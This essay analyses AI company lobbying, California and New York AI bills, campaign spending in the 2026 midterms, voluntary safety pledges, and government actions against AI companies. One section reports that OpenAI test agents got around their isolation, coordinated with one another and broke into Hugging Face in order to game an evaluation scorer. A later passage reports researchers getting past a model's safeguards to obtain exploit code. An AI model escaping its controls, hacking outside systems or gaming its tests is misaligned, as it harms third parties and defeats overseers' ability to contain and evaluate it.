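Companies must disclose part of their political spending, and the drafts of the laws they tried to change are public. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on lobbying the federal government, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Meta spent $5.9 million, the most of any big technology company (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026).

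The table shows earlier quarters by company. The 2025 figures come from Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) and Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*. The 2026 figures come from Issue One, a group that campaigns for political reform.

| Company | July to September 2025 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.8 million | Nearly $6 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $3.6 million | $5.3 million |
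| Microsoft | $2 million | About $3 million |
| Anthropic | $1.01 million | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | $1.9 million | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $920,000 | $1.2 million |

Issue One's figures for Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI add up to $4.42 million. POGO reports that the same three companies raised their spending 23% to $7.5 million in the next quarter, which implies they spent about $6.1 million in the quarter Issue One covers. The two groups must be counting differently, so their figures aren't safe to combine.

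By either count, the sums are tiny for companies of this size. Investors value Anthropic at close to $1 trillion. At its second-quarter rate, it would spend about $8 a year on federal lobbying for every $1 million of that value.

### What a lobbying report records

A company that lobbies Congress or federal agencies must file a quarterly report giving its total lobbying spending, the subjects and bills its lobbyists discussed, the lobbyists' names, and the agencies or houses of Congress they contacted. Anthropic's report for the second quarter of 2026 listed export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, and meetings with both houses of Congress, the White House and the Commerce Department, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

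A company doesn't have to state its position in the report, so a reader couldn't tell from the form alone whether Anthropic had asked for tighter export controls or looser ones. The company also doesn't have to divide its total by subject. Meta lobbies on content moderation, taxes and children's safety online as well as AI, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of its $5.9 million concerned AI. The reports also omit lobbying of state governments, advertising, donations to think tanks, and advisers who spend less than a fifth of their time for a client on lobbying.

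Bloomberg Law's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* (2026) used a broader count and found that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. Some of that money came from AI's opponents. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants AI companies to respect musicians' copyright, paid lobbyists more than $1 million that year, according to Bloomberg Government.

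The American defence industry spends a similar amount on federal lobbying, roughly $150 million in 2024 according to OpenSecrets, which compiles the filings. No good figures exist for lobbying by the missile makers Eisenhower complained about, because the 1946 lobbying law was easy to avoid and the Supreme Court narrowed it in 1954.

### California and New York

The texts of bills are better evidence of influence than spending totals, because readers can compare what companies asked for with what legislators wrote. In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to have a safety plan, a way to shut the model down and, from 2026, an annual outside audit. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

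Anthropic wrote to legislators that July, asking them to drop a planned regulatory agency and to bar the state from suing a developer over poor precautions before any harm had occurred. In August the legislature dropped the agency and greatly narrowed the state's power to sue before harm occurred. Anthropic then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz still opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that Congress should make such rules.

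The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models for their size and ignored whether they were used in risky settings. The companies got the result they wanted, but Nancy Pelosi, several other Democrats in Congress and some prominent AI researchers had also opposed the bill, and Newsom may have agreed with them.

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, which requires developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. Legislators removed an earlier draft's requirement for outside audits starting in 2030. Anthropic endorsed the bill. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat a company as compliant if it followed the European Union's code of practice or had a testing agreement with the federal government. OpenAI got much less,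 since the law lets California accept equivalent federal rules only for incident reporting.

New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025 by large majorities. Technology companies and investors lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul to reject or weaken it. In December, Transformer, a publication about AI policy, reported that she was trying to turn it into a copy of SB 53. She signed it later that month after legislators agreed to amend it.

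| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test for coverage | Model cost over $100 million to train | Company revenue over $500 million for the main duties | Over $100 million spent on training | Company revenue over $500 million |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Time to report a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
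| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, 30% for repeat offences | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The surviving laws help the two states see what developers are doing but give them little power to stop it. Both legislatures passed a ban on dangerous releases, but neither governor accepted it. A company may find it easier to persuade one governor to block a bill than dozens of legislators, and governors worry about companies leaving. But governors also have staff who can spot a badly drafted law, so their doubts don't prove that they were serving the industry.

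Timothy Carney, a conservative columnist, argues in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (2026) that "capture" is the wrong word because the largest AI companies are behind the rules in the first place. His claim fits Stigler's theory that big firms use regulation to keep out small ones, and Anthropic did support SB 53. But the law's main duties apply only to companies with over $500 million in revenue, so small firms are exempt from them.

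### The fight over state laws

Many companies wanted Congress to override state AI laws. This was a dominant subject of AI lobbying in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026). In March of that year, OpenAI asked the White House for federal relief from state rules. In May, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a tax and spending bill. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the ban.

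The Senate softened the ban by making it a condition for receiving some broadband money. Ted Cruz, its main Senate sponsor, then agreed with fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn to shorten it to five years and exempt some laws on child safety and on copying people's voices and likenesses. Blackburn represents Tennessee, which has a large music industry and had recently passed such a law. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* recounts that she backed out of the deal within a day. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

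The margin exaggerates the opposition, because senators who had supported the ban, including Cruz, voted to remove it once it was bound to fail. The vote was still a serious defeat for some of the world's richest companies. Their opponents included most state attorneys general, Republican governors, children's groups and musicians. Olson's theory predicts that scattered citizens will struggle to organise against an industry, but many of these opponents were already organised for other reasons.

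The companies' allies tried again that autumn to get them the exemption they wanted from Congress, this time through the annual defence bill, but failed. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a team to sue states over their AI laws. He also directed the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome and withhold some broadband money from those states. The order gave companies powerful federal support in court, but a president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so they still had to obey SB 53.

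Nvidia spent much less on lobbying than Meta in 2025 but got more of what it wanted from Congress. Lawmakers dropped proposed limits on chipmakers' sales to China from the same defence bill, according to Bloomberg Government. Nvidia had raised its lobbying spending from $80,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to $1.9 million a year later. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* describes the looser rules on chips as one of the rewards for the industry's big spenders. Lobbying may have helped, but the White House also opposed the limits, partly because of a trade truce with China and a belief in exporting American technology.

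### The European code

The European Union began drafting a code of practice for general-purpose models after it had passed its AI Act, so companies were arguing about how to comply with a binding law. The code is voluntary, but signing it gives a company a simpler way to show that it is obeying the Act. Independent experts wrote the drafts, and about a thousand people and organisations could comment. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against business lobbying, complained that the model developers got separate workshops with the drafters.

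Companies asked for a shorter code with fewer duties beyond those in the Act. They objected especially to compulsory outside testing and to parts of the copyright chapter. The final version, published in July 2025, requires signatories to have outsiders evaluate their riskiest models. It exempts them if the model is as safe as one already assessed or if they can't find a qualified evaluator. Signatories must also send the EU's AI Office their safety plans and reports on each model, and report serious incidents.

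OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The code's exceptions gave companies part of what they wanted, but it still goes further on outside testing than SB 53 does. The drafters were in a stronger position than California's legislators because a company that rejected the code would still have to comply with the Act in some other way.

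### Who paid for the midterm campaigns

The fight over state laws moved into elections. A super PAC is an American campaign group that can raise and spend unlimited money as long as it doesn't coordinate with a candidate. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) calculates that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to such groups and allied non-profits before the 2026 midterms. Most of that money hadn't gone directly into federal races by the time people voted. In *The AI Factions* (2026), Gage counts $72.3 million of reported spending on candidates by AI-focused super PACs up to 6 November:

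| Groups | Main funders | What they wanted | Results in November, by Gage's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman with Anna Brockman ($25 million) | A single federal law overriding state laws, and little regulation | Lost all three competitive races it entered |
| Public First | Anthropic ($40 million), with smaller gifts from Amodei and Anthropic researchers | Binding safety rules for frontier models, supported by both parties | Its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost |
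| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | To make the AI industry's money a liability for candidates | Every candidate they opposed lost |

Leading the Future and its allies spent $27.9 million of the total, and groups that favour safety rules or oppose the industry spent $44.4 million. These figures conflict with what Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a non-profit that wants stricter rules, told POGO: "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Much of the $44.4 million came from Anthropic, itself an AI company. Anthropic might gain if new rules burdened its rivals more, though it would also have to obey them.

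These totals leave a lot out. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that The Intercept found Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog alleges broke disclosure rules. Both sides also spent on state elections (Chenoweth, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, 2026). Meta set aside $65 million to elect friendly state officials.

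The largest fight was over Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act and then ran for Congress. Leading the Future and Public First spent $50.7 million on primaries across the country, 42% of it to support or oppose him. He lost in June to Micah Lasher, a former aide to the retiring congressman. Lasher's tie to the congressman could explain the result as well as the advertising could. Bores said the spending had drawn attention to AI, but legislators in other states might mainly notice that he lost.

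Voters who saw the advertisements may not have learned that they had anything to do with AI. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) studied more than 300 online video campaigns. One told voters in Utah that a Democrat had "fought back against MAGA", while another in Texas praised a Republican as a "MAGA warrior". A group that advertises like this is trying to gain an ally in Congress, from either party, without asking voters to agree with it about AI.

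### The November result

Democrats took 256 seats in the House and 55 in the Senate, with a few races still uncalled, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). The law firm says AI became a prominent issue, and candidates of both parties campaigned on jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) judges that the industry's groups did poorly and the safety groups "won big", but that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

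The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* gives AI more credit, tracing the Democrats' victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about technology. An NBC exit poll supports this to some extent, since 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. But people who already meant to vote for a party can easily agree that one more issue mattered. The local ballot measures are clearer evidence because they were only about data centres, and voters went against data centres in 40 of 41.

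The safety groups' success looks less impressive once party is taken into account, because Democrats won almost all the races involved. Gage names nine candidates whom Public First supported; all four Democrats won, and four of the five Republicans lost. The three Leading the Future candidates who lost were also Republicans. In one Florida district the two networks supported opposing candidates, and the Democrat, supported by Leading the Future, won. The other safety-minded groups opposed ten people, nine of them Republicans.

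Leading the Future spent at least $3.2 million in South Carolina supporting Darline Graham, who lost to an opponent who nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Public First called the result "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", in a statement reported by Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The race suggests that the industry's support can backfire, but Democrats also won in Kansas and Texas that night, so the nickname may have made little difference.

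### Why the totals don't measure influence

A group can make its record look good by choosing easy races. Fairshake, a cryptocurrency group whose methods Leading the Future copied, claimed a success rate of about 92% in 2026. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half its money went to candidates who lost.

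A poor record doesn't prove that the money was useless either. Companies have little reason to spend on politicians who already agree with them, and most reason to spend when a costly law might pass. Suppose one bill is certain to fail and a company spends nothing on it, while another has a 90% chance of passing and the company spends $5 million to reduce that to 80%. If the second law would cost the company $1 billion, the reduction is worth $100 million. But that law will probably still pass, so anyone comparing spending with results across the two bills would conclude that lobbying hurt the company.

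Money can also influence legislators without being spent. White thinks much of the cryptocurrency industry's power came from legislators' fear of its campaign groups, and Hashim expects members of Congress to fear the AI industry's groups less after November. Filings don't record the bills that legislators were too afraid to introduce. Leading the Future has more than $20 million left for 2028, which could still worry some members.

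Researchers have estimated the effect of lobbying more directly in other industries. Kang (2016), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, modelled how spending for and against energy policies changed their chance of becoming law. The effect was very small, but the average return was over 130% because the policies were worth so much. For example, if $4 million of lobbying lowered the chance of a $1 billion loss from 60% to 59%, it would save an expected $10 million. There seems to be no comparable estimate for AI laws, and one would be hard to make because there are so few of them.

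*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), the best-known early study of capture in AI, drew on interviews with 17 experts on American AI policy about how the industry influenced it. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favoured some goals too heavily. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or steering what politicians discuss, and 13 mentioned advocacy, including lobbying. Ten mentioned the industry's influence on academics, often through funding, and nine its control of information. Seven mentioned officials' respect for the industry's prestige, and seven its influence on the media.

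Lobbying reports don't record most of these channels, so the study is a useful warning that the spending figures are incomplete. But it covered only 17 people, and they weren't chosen at random. The number who mentioned a channel shows how familiar it is to them, not how well it works. They were also describing the politics of 2024 or earlier, before the industry had large campaign groups of its own.

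Existing rules matter as much as money. In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner and colleagues (2009) followed 98 issues in Washington and found only a weak link between a side's resources and its success. They argued that existing policy favours those who were powerful in the past, and that changing it is much harder than defending it. In AI policy, the difficulty of change helps companies that oppose regulation, because there were few rules when the debate began and they win whenever Congress does nothing. The same difficulty hurts them when they want Congress to override rules that states have already adopted.

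Hashim expects the new Congress to pass a law early in 2027 that requires developers to test their most powerful models and get approval for them. WilmerHale expects subpoenas, and questions about whether industry pressure influenced chip licences and about companies' donations to the White House ballroom. The subpoenas could produce emails and meeting notes, which would show what the companies asked for in much more detail than the quarterly reports do.

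## Company conduct: commercial pressure and voluntary promises

Congress may soon learn more about what AI companies asked for in private. It is easier to see what they do voluntarily, because they have made many public promises that no law enforces. If profit drives their conduct, we would expect them to keep these promises only as long as doing so doesn't reduce sales or let a rival get ahead.

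### Two audits

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight promises to Joe Biden's White House, including promises to test their models for dangers and share information about risks. Nine more had signed by July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. A company scored a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had met the indicator.

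The 16 companies averaged 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. They did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need in order to copy it. They averaged 17% there, and 11 companies scored zero.

A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, which doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. A company may have good reasons to keep quiet about its security, and some signatories hardly train models of their own. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The researchers also couldn't tell whether the promises changed what the companies did.

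The ranking doesn't fully fit the profit argument. The six highest scorers were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, and they include the companies competing hardest to build the best models. These six may care more about looking safe, or may just have more staff to write reports.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is newer and harsher. In the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies from A+ to F on 37 indicators. The table includes their grades for safety frameworks (a company's rules for finding and handling dangerous abilities in its models) and existential safety (preparations for AI that could escape human control).

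| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety frameworks, 2026 | Existential safety, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | F |

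Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of the graders share its worries. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the institute's survey, which may have lowered their grades, and three of the four failed. Mistral complains that the index penalises companies that let customers download models and add their own safety controls. These are fair reasons to distrust the exact grades, but they matter less for the reviewers' most serious charge, which anyone can check against the companies' published policies.

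### Promises loosened and kept

Critics accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of weakening or dropping pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to certain danger levels. Keeping such a pledge requires no sacrifice until a company is about to build a dangerous model. Pausing then could put it behind its competitors.

Anthropic promised in 2023 not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards, but dropped that promise in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead. In April 2025, OpenAI had said it might relax its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, though it promised to announce any such change and keep its protections stronger than the rival's.

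In February 2025, Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. Its executives cited global competition and said democracies should lead in AI.

OpenAI has also changed how it explains its past caution. In 2019 it released its GPT-2 model in stages because it feared misuse. In March 2025 it wrote that such caution suited a world in which very powerful AI arrived in one leap. It now expected gradual progress and thought it learned about safety by releasing models. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting history. He thought the new position favoured releasing a model unless somebody had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025).

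Most of these explanations are about rivals, and none mentions profit. A government laboratory that feared a foreign one could give the same reasons. The reasons may be right, since the world might be no safer if the most careful company stopped and the others didn't. But a company that will pause only when its rivals do has promised very little, because the pledge was supposed to hold even when rivals were close behind.

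Companies have kept some costly limits too. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was pacing its progress so that it could make "very confident safety cases", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Anthropic kept its bans on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons even when the Pentagon wanted them lifted. Amodei said such surveillance was incompatible with democratic values and that today's models weren't reliable enough to control weapons alone. Refusing a large customer is decent evidence that profit doesn't determine every company decision. OpenAI's halt is weaker evidence, because it came when the company badly needed to repair its reputation.

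### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks without a person directing each step. OpenAI had meant to keep them apart from one another and off the internet, but they got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

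METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack with help from another research group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated on an improvised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many of the agents had unsolvable tasks and were looking for a way to cheat. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, more than to steal answers. They had misunderstood the scorer, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

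The evidence of commercial pressure comes from OpenAI's employees. According to a New York Times report summarised in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), some warned managers that nobody was monitoring new models properly during tests, and managers replied that testing had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) adds that the Times had seen company emails in which executives asked for faster testing.

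OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot" and gives a less commercial explanation. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and was running with reduced safeguards so testers could see what it could do. One team had noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know the extent of this activity. The two accounts are compatible, since a company hurrying to release one model may supervise its other models badly.

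OpenAI publicly admitted its part on 21 July, a day after connecting its agents to the attack. Fortune (2026) reported three days later that AI executives were demanding more details and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged questions. The company promised a full technical report and published it on 26 August. It was slower to disclose another incident. According to Görgen, OpenAI learned in August that an agent had broken into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system, in June, but it didn't tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it wrote to a public mailbox.

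METR's investigation was more independent than an internal review, but it depended on OpenAI's goodwill. OpenAI chose the dates and questions, and excluded its own response to the incident. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment, but accepted about $400,000 of free computing credits for their experiments. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. METR says that, apart from the removals the report notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

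METR also discloses that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected its judgement calls during drafting, though it stands by its conclusions. Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors don't have this worry, because a reactor's owner can't refuse the next visit. METR wants future investigations to trace misbehaviour to the training that caused it and to check whether the company's remedies would work, which could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

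OpenAI also judges for itself which of its own rules apply. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that safety experts interpret the attack as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability. Its author is engaged to an Anthropic employee. OpenAI's policy requires strong safeguards for a critical model even during development, but no outside body can rule that a model has reached that level.

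### Three dismissals

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found the three broke its policies on sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that managers had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. According to the Associated Press, the researchers wrote in a joint letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

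Outsiders can't judge who is right without seeing what the researchers shared. OpenAI has legitimate secrets, and an employee can be right about a danger and still break a reasonable rule. But even by OpenAI's own account, the company alone decides what its safety staff may tell the people who evaluate it. Outside evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look, and those employees now know that a misjudged message could get them fired. State ownership wouldn't necessarily help, since the Atomic Energy Act set penalties far worse than dismissal for revealing nuclear secrets.

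### The White House pact

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with the leaders of six companies: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI. Trump called it "morally binding".

The pact asks each company for four layers of checks, which Free Press Journal's *Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) quotes in detail. The company monitors its models during and after training for dangers such as helping with biological or chemical threats or hacking into other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that problems get fixed. An independent outside auditor checks the same controls, and an independent committee of the company's directors receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

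No public authority receives these reports, and the White House announced no penalty for breaking the pact. Trump said he would name someone to oversee it and suggested a committee of about ten people. When asked about outside checks, he said it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models."

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission under Barack Obama, objects mainly that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight (Wheeler 2026, *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*). The pact's wording supports this objection, because the auditor must judge whether the controls are "operating as intended" and the company decides what it intends. A company that tested properly for only two dangers could pass its audit while ignoring a third.

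Wheeler had already written of the administration's earlier AI policy that "Power does not regulate itself". He publishes with the Brookings Institution and was criticising two of its donors, Google and Meta.

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono considers the pact a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves questions unanswered. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the pact needs binding enforcement or federal oversight. The history of the Peach Bottom nuclear plant supports the Atlantic Council's view, because the reactor owners' own inspectors changed little there until the government stepped in.

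The pact also repeats a fault of the 2023 promises. Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had kept its word, and let the public check that evidence. On the terms published so far, someone repeating their study in 2028 would again have to search the companies' websites. Still, the text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time", and a legislature could do so fairly easily by specifying which dangers to test for and requiring that the reports go to a regulator.

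### Companies that ask for limits

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in, more than 1,100 AI company employees published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Many AI employees own shares in their companies, so some signatories could lose money if the government did what they asked.

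Amodei called for a slowdown in September, with support from Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He added details in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He opposes a general pause but wants compulsory risk assessments and outside testing, evaluators working inside the laboratories, and government power to block risky training. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

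On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. According to The Next Web, they suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. Kaplan replied for Anthropic four days later that this measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Such limits work only if ability is measured well, and each company has a reason to prefer a measure that makes its own models look less advanced.

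These proposals don't show that companies have stopped caring about profit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two companies must each decide whether to pause before training a riskier model. Each earns $10 billion if both carry on and $9 billion if both pause. If only one pauses, it earns $4 billion and its rival earns $15 billion. Each company that carries on adds a 1% chance of a disaster that would cost both of them $300 billion, or an expected loss of $3 billion each. One company's expected result is then:

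| | Rival pauses | Rival carries on |
|---|---|---|
| **Company pauses** | $9 billion | $1 billion |
| **Company carries on** | $12 billion | $4 billion |

Each company does better by carrying on, whatever its rival does, so both carry on and expect $4 billion. A law that made both pause would raise that to $9 billion each. A company that cares only about its own money can therefore refuse to pause alone and still sincerely ask the government to make everyone pause. Fortune (2026) likewise argues that a company's internal policies can't solve a problem created by its competitors. But an American law wouldn't cover Chinese companies, so it would remove only part of the pressure.

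David Sacks, the president's adviser, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The charge has some basis in economics. If the required assessments cost $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion of revenue would spend 0.1% of it on them, while a start-up with $100 million would spend 50%. Such rules could hurt Sacks's own AI investments, but his charge could still be right.

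A company may support regulation because it fears the race or because it wants to keep out newcomers, and these motives predict different behaviour when a rule burdens the company more than its rivals. A company that fears the race should accept an exemption for firms whose models are far behind the best, because those firms add little danger. It should also tolerate a regulator it neither chooses nor pays. A company that wants to keep out newcomers should lobby against the exemption and seek influence over who writes the tests. The amendments each company requests when Congress next drafts a bill would be much better evidence of its motive than its chief executive's essays.

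Companies' conduct so far has been mixed. Anthropic supported California's SB 53, which exempts small firms from its main duties, and the waiting period Amodei proposes would first affect whoever has the strongest model. Both count against Sacks's explanation, though SB 53 was easy to obey. OpenAI's record is less consistent. Wheeler (2023) recounts in *The three challenges of AI regulation* that Altman asked the Senate in May 2023 for an agency that could license powerful AI and revoke those licences. The next year, OpenAI opposed a California bill stricter than SB 53, saying such rules should be left to Congress. Brockman, who now proposes shared limits, has also helped fund a campaign group that wants little regulation.

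OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been planning their own standards body since July, which would, among other things, decide how companies report incidents, according to Görgen. AI executives offered the G7 governments a similar arrangement with shared standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting the offer if governments and civil society help set the standards and can enforce them. If a company withdrew its offer because of those conditions, Sacks's charge would be more believable.

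### Charters meant to restrain profit

Some founders expected commercial pressure and tried to design their companies to resist it. OpenAI put its for-profit business under a non-profit board and capped its earliest investors' returns at 100 times their investment. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, the chief executive, saying that he hadn't been consistently candid with it. The board had the legal power to do this, but almost all the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and he was back within five days. The staff may have trusted him more than the board, but many also owned shares that they were about to sell at a high price.

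When OpenAI dropped its caps on investors' profits and became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, the non-profit, now a foundation, kept about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint directors. The board's safety committee has real power because it can halt a release, but it is part of the company it restrains. It oversaw the company's review of the Hugging Face attack.

The directors of a public benefit corporation must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. In Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are registered, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue them for failing to do so, which excludes most of the people a dangerous model might harm. The status is also easy to give up. Musk's xAI began as a public benefit corporation in Nevada and dropped the status in 2024. DeepMind spent years negotiating with its owner, Google, for more independence,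 but the talks failed in 2021.

Anthropic's arrangement is stronger on paper. A trust whose members own no shares in Anthropic can choose a majority of the company's directors. But under the terms Anthropic published in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. In September 2026 the company was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation above $2 trillion. Görgen notes that about 80 of the 261 pages in its prospectus describe risks, including existential risks to humanity. Warning investors protects a company if they later sue, and it gives them notice that the directors may sometimes put safety before returns. Investors who buy anyway will have less reason to complain when that happens, though they could still vote to weaken the trust.

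## Cases in which governments overruled or part-owned AI companies

The US government took Anthropic's best model off the market in June 2026, and neither the company's trustees nor its shareholders had any say. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring foreign nationals from using two models without a licence. The company had released both models that Tuesday. The ban applied even inside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to the law firm Spencer Fane, Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply and couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected to the recall of a product that hundreds of millions of people could use.

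That Friday, an elected government overruled an AI company with one letter. David French worried about a world in which no elected government has a say over such companies.

### The June order

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable was for the public, and smaller automated systems monitored its conversations and blocked requests that might help a hacker. Mythos had fewer restrictions and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations, for finding and repairing weaknesses in software.

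The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and competes with it, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that older models, including one from OpenAI and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration.

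If that is right, the order did very little to reduce the danger, because a hacker could have used one of the other models the same day. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in the result. But the letter gave no details of the government's concern, so outsiders have no official account to compare with the company's.

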